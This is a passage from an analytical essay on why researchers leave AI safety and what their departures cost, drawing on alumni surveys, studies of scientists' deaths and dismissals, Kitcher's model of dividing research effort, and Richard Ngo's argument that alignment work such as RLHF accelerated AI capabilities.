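Later figures are vaguer. MATS told applicants for its summer 2026 programme that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but gave no response rate. It also surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025. The 123 who replied were mostly the more engaged alumni, and the survey's summary and results table give different figures for how many work at safety organisations. According to MATS's career records, alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1. If 80% are in safety, about 10% would be in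 capabilities, several times the share in the 2024 survey. A rough hand count of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships found about 4.5% at leading AI companies but outside the safety teams.

All of these figures are snapshots, so estimating an exit rate from one takes some guesswork. If everyone in a cohort began in AI safety and 80% were still there two years later, about 11% would have left each year. But some alumni never found a safety job, so they shouldn't be counted as having left.

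Figures for single employers can overstate the field's losses, because they count departing staff who may still be in the field. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company once had about 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI and that only about 16 remained. Several of the others, including Leike, had gone to Anthropic to do similar work, so the field lost far fewer people than OpenAI did.

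### What colleagues lose

A team may publish less after someone leaves, but it may already have been doing badly, which could be why the person left. Economists have avoided this problem in other sciences by studying deaths and political dismissals, which have little to do with how well a team's research was going.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and didn't recover. It fell most for those who worked on closely related topics, while physical distance mattered much less, which suggests that losing the scientist's ideas hurt their work more than losing the scientist's company. For a scientist with 20 co-authors, a 6% loss each adds up to more than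 one average co-author's entire output.

The same deaths can also help a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) examines the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while active. After a scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the area. But people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many came from other fields and had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader while the leader was alive. Fewer newcomers arrived where the leader's former collaborators still had influence over funding and journals, or where researchers in the area were closely connected.

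Fabian Waldinger studied how German university departments fared after the Nazi government dismissed many of their scientists, mostly because they were Jewish. From 1933, about 18% of university mathematicians lost their posts. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians while some universities lost none, so Waldinger could compare how departments changed after the dismissals. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found no effect on the output of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained, even when they had lost very distinguished colleagues.

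Losing scientists did hurt both students and departments. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) found that doctoral students were about 10 percentage points more likely to become full professors when the quality of their mathematics department was one standard deviation higher. His *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) estimated that losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted. Wartime bombing that destroyed 10% of a department's buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

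The colleagues Waldinger studied and the co-authors Azoulay studied probably fared differently because they depended on the missing person to different degrees. Professors in the same small department often worked on unrelated problems, whereas co-authors shared a project. An early draft of Waldinger's 2012 paper found losses of more than 10% among physicists and chemists who had lost a co-author. Many of the dismissed scientists also kept publishing abroad, so their former colleagues could still read their new work, while the scientists in Azoulay's study had died.

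A safety researcher who moves to health technology stops producing ideas about AI safety, but former colleagues can still phone them to ask why an experiment failed. Most leavers also aren't the most eminent people in their field, so the 5–8% figure is probably too high for the typical co-author. The German evidence suggests that junior researchers who need a supervisor have the most to lose, and their losses would be easy to miss in a count of established colleagues' papers.

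It is less clear whether newcomers would replace someone who founded a research direction. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field where the same few donors fund many of the organisations and colleagues are often friends, partners or housemates. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. In this respect, AI safety resembles the closely connected areas where Azoulay and colleagues found fewer newcomers. But the number of people trying to get into AI safety is growing quickly, so the barrier may be lower than these friendships suggest.

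### Whether a departure makes room

If a field has too few jobs, a departure can help whoever gets the vacancy. The best evidence on crowding comes from the reverse case, when many skilled people suddenly arrived.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and several hundred settled in the United States. Soviet mathematicians had been especially strong in some subjects and had done little in others, so *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares American mathematicians whose earlier work overlapped with the newcomers' specialities to those whose work didn't. Those with more overlap published less afterwards and were less likely to write an outstanding paper. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made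 up for the ones the Americans no longer wrote, but there was no sign that the total grew much.

If AI safety worked like this, the field would lose almost nothing when a researcher left, because somebody who had been crowded out would do the work. But the number of university posts in mathematics was nearly fixed, and arrivals can have a very different effect where a field has room to grow. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that after Jewish chemists fled Germany for the United States, American inventors' patents rose by 31% in the émigrés' specialities, mainly because the émigrés attracted new people to those subjects.

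MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applicants. In 2023 MATS had already called it a real concern that training programmes might produce more aspiring alignment researchers than there were jobs for them. If a beginner leaves the field, someone similar will probably take their place within months.

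The programme matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, and its staff consider good mentors much scarcer than good fellows. If a mentor leaves and the programme can't find another, it loses a place or two in every later round, however many people apply. The same number of departures could therefore relieve crowding or make it worse, depending on how senior the leavers are.

### Spreading people across research directions

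Departures also change what the remaining researchers work on. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do badly even if all its members choose their methods sensibly. If everyone picks the most promising method, nobody tries the second-best, which might be the one that works.

Suppose that 100 researchers can choose between two independent approaches. If n people work on an approach, its chance of success is

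p(n) = m(1 − e^(−n/20))

where m is the highest chance it can reach. Let m be 40% for approach A and 20% for approach B.

| People on A and B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 72 and 28 | 39% | 15% | 48% |
| 60 and 40 | 38% | 17% | 49% |

With the same number of people on each, approach A is more likely to work than approach B, so researchers who consider only which is more likely to work will all choose A. But the community would do best with about 40 of them on B, because the last 40 people on A raise its chance of success by only about 2 percentage points.

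Kitcher finds, surprisingly, that a desire for fame can help. Suppose the people on a successful approach share the credit equally. With everyone on A, each can expect about 0.4% of the credit for a solution. The first person to switch to B can expect about 1%, because they wouldn't share it with anyone. People will keep switching until the two expected shares are equal, which happens with 72 on A and 28 on B. This selfish community has a 48% chance of success, compared with 40% for the high-minded one.

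In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that scientists give nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first because a second discovery of the same thing is usually worth little to society. Rewarding only the winner draws more people to the most promising approach than also rewarding runners-up would, and he argues that this division of researchers is closer to the ideal. AI safety may be an exception, since a company can use two independent safeguards together in case one fails. If so, giving credit only to the first success would leave too few people working on a second safeguard.

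Researchers who care only about impact resemble Kitcher's high-minded community, and they can make the same mistake when they leave. In the earlier worked example, the marginal researcher in a field of 600 reduced the risk by 0.0012 percentage points. Suppose each of the 600 could take another job and do as much good there as they would by reducing the risk by 0.0014 points. Each would then be right to leave if the others stayed.

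But marginal impact in that model is 0.72/n, so it rises as people leave. It reaches 0.0014, the impact each leaver would have elsewhere, when about 514 people remain, so the field should lose about 86. The estimate is correct for one departure but not for 300 at once. If all 600 read it and half resigned in the same month, the field would lose 0.5 points and the leavers would gain only 0.42 elsewhere.

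If people leave one at a time and tell others, the rest can revise their estimates. If they can't see what others are doing, each could leave with a probability of about one in seven, for an expected 86 departures. Because people differ, it would be better if the 86 were those with the best alternatives. A reader persuaded by an argument for leaving has reason to ask how many others are reading it.

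Researchers follow one another into research directions, though they rarely resign together. Transformer argues that safety research is concentrated in a few small clusters instead of being spread across more approaches. In the discussion of Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an essay on the history of alignment research, one commenter gave the example of Redwood Research's work on control. The commenter thought Redwood had chosen control for reasons specific to its circumstances at the time, and that many junior people had taken it up without understanding those reasons. Redwood has since moved towards other questions, and the commenter worried that people would copy those too. One suggested remedy was to merge most of the field's nonprofits into one organisation whose head would assign people to projects. That could prevent accidental crowding, but it would make everyone dependent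 on one person's judgement.

Training programmes can also spread people across research areas. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, compared MATS to an index fund that holds many theories of how to make AI safe. At the start of 2026, about 27% of its programme was on testing what models can do, 26% on interpretability, 18% on oversight and control, 12% on the theory of agents, 10% on governance and 9% on security. This mix affects only where people start. Someone who trained in a rare speciality may still leave it a year later because everyone they meet works on something else.

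### How leaving changes the average opinion

Imagine 100 safety researchers, half of whom think alignment is hard and half of whom think it is easy. People in the first group believe that their work is badly needed, so only 5% of them leave each year. Those in the second see less need for it, and 20% leave. After five years, with nobody joining, the numbers are

50 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 39 and 50 × 0.80⁵ ≈ 16

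Suppose researchers are evenly split on whether alignment is hard, and then some leave the field. If 70% of the 55 who remain think it is hard, a survey would show a shift toward that view even though nobody had changed their mind. A newcomer might take the shift as a sign that the evidence had become more worrying.

Hiring doesn't remove this selection effect. Even if the field replaces everyone who leaves and half the newcomers think alignment is hard, the share of researchers who think so rises to about 65% after five years and eventually to 80%. More than half of newcomers probably think alignment is hard, since people who expect it to be easy have less reason to apply.

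Despair can have the opposite effect, and it was part of the reason Benson-Tilsen and MIRI put other work ahead of alignment research. If the 50 researchers who think alignment is hard leave at 20% a year instead, the same calculation shows that 70% of the remaining researchers think it is easy.

Researchers who think the problem is easy and those who think it is hopeless may both leave. Suppose that 25 people think it is easy, 25 think it is hopeless, and 50 think it is hard but solvable. If a fifth of each of the first two groups leaves every year, but only a twentieth of the third, about 70% of those remaining after five years will think the problem is hard but solvable. That view gives people the best reason to stay, so we would expect most of the field to hold it whether or not it is true.

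Nobody has measured how large any of these effects is in AI safety. That would require surveying the same people every year, including those who have left. Until then, polls of current researchers' views on AI will also reflect their reasons for staying. A poll of staff at safety organisations, for example, would probably miss an optimist like Garriga-Alonso, who now works independently.

### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

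The estimates so far count each departure as a loss of safety research, but Ngo argues that much of what the field called alignment research advanced AI capabilities, and that the distinction between the two is now mostly meaningless. He worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018, joined OpenAI in 2021, and has since left the AI companies.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Christiano, Irving, Leike and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, developed it at OpenAI and DeepMind. Some of them saw it as a first step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

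Several safety-minded researchers at OpenAI worked on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. Someone who was around the team at the time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into AI.

Ngo tells similar stories about DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, which had paid little attention to language models. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, his arrival led the company to take them seriously. Irving helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment. Ngo objects that such assistants barely existed at the time, so the company was building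 one to have something to align.

Ngo thinks this happened because arguments about marginal impact are too flexible. People at OpenAI argued, for example, that rapid progress now would use up the easy improvements and so prevent a more dangerous jump later. Each of them could pick the part of AI they wanted to speed up and assume something else would limit progress. Ngo compares this to an investor who knows the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts.

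He complains that people who set out to do one thing ended up doing the opposite, and that their colleagues were too afraid of powerful people to say so. He doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. He counts himself among the colleagues who were afraid, because he recently found that he had once voted down a post criticising AI companies, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. After readers gave him new evidence, he withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with size.

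One counterargument is that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the idea was already "in the water", though he was undecided about whether the work had been unnecessarily harmful. If others would have developed it a year later, the researchers only brought it forward by a year, and their marginal impact on capabilities was much smaller than ChatGPT's success suggests. Kidd also doubts that an extra year or two would have helped safety much, because the field was so small then. Some research, such as experiments where models debate each other, became possible only once models were good enough.

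Ngo has a good answer to part of this. The people most likely to have done the work instead were often other safety researchers, at DeepMind or Anthropic, who used the same excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Each was replaceable, but if all of them had declined, the delay might have been longer than Kidd supposes.

Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT, since training a model to imitate good conversations would have had nearly the same effect. Ngo replied that OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model over 100 times larger. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, pointed out that the small model had been trained to please those raters, so the comparison probably makes it look better than it was. Estimating the harm would require knowing how much later a comparable product would have appeared without RLHF, and the evidence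 doesn't show that.

Other critics accept more of Ngo's account of the history but doubt his remedy, which is to favour deep scientific understanding and be more willing to give up money and influence. The head of Anthropic's team on supervising advanced AI objected that science suffers when people restrict which questions researchers may ask.

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described the disadvantages of holding back research that could make AI more capable. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to improve language models, such as giving them space to write down their reasoning. It published nothing about these ideas and worked on other things. Researchers get no credit for papers they don't write, and for some years the group had trouble raising money and keeping people, although its funding has grown since 2026. Kulveit also noted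 that Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, got much of his audience by having worked at OpenAI. If Kokotajlo had been more cautious, he would never have joined the company, and few people would have heard of him.

If Ngo is even partly right, the effect of a departure depends on what the person was doing and where they go next. If someone stops making a company's chatbot more helpful, the loss to safety may be small and the slowdown in capabilities may be welcome. But if they then join a rival, as Irving did, the rival may catch up. The alumni figures can't distinguish these cases. Fellows on safety teams at AI companies mostly described their work to MATS as alignment or control, and Ngo would probably count some of it as capabilities research. On his view, even a programme that sent all its alumni into safety jobs might speed up AI.

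### What leavers can tell those who stay

People who have left can often speak more freely than those who still need the field's grants and goodwill. Ngo wants leading researchers to publish honest retrospectives, and to say in advance which beliefs a decision depends on, so that others can see when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. He gives Christiano some credit for writing about RLHF but finds what he wrote defensive. He thinks Irving's nearest attempt is his explanation of why he joined AISI, where Irving wrote that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. Irving thought the arguments for such work were often correct but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

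A researcher's account of leaving is most useful when it separates what they learned about the problem from what they learned about themselves. Coordinal's founder gave benchmark scores, costs and dates that anyone planning a similar company can use. Möhn's list of reasons shows why readers shouldn't take his exit as a judgment of the field. A resignation letter that mentions only values or exhaustion can't help a colleague decide whether to continue the project.

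Much of the relevant information never becomes public. Confidentiality agreements cover some of it, including Sharma's internal documents. A former OpenAI employee, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering. Researchers who expected trouble sometimes avoided a project altogether, which left outsiders with nothing to learn from.

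Published accounts of why researchers leave are a poor sample. People write them when they have a strong opinion, an audience or a new organisation to explain, while those who take ordinary software jobs mostly say nothing. Ten essays by people who left because alignment seemed easy wouldn't show that most leavers think so. Employers and grantmakers could learn more by using a short form to ask every leaver about their last project, their next job, their main reason for going and what would bring them back. With the leavers' consent, they could publish anonymous totals.

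A postmortem can be worth writing even if it helps only one person. If it takes two weeks to write and could save another researcher six months on the same dead end, it saves time on average when the chance of that is above 1 in 13. Only the person leaving can write it quickly, since a successor would have to reconstruct the failed experiments from old code and half-remembered conversations. A leaver should keep some things private, such as a discarded idea that would make models more capable. For most projects, though, the notes are easiest to write in the last two weeks of the job, while the data are still at hand and colleagues can correct mistakes.
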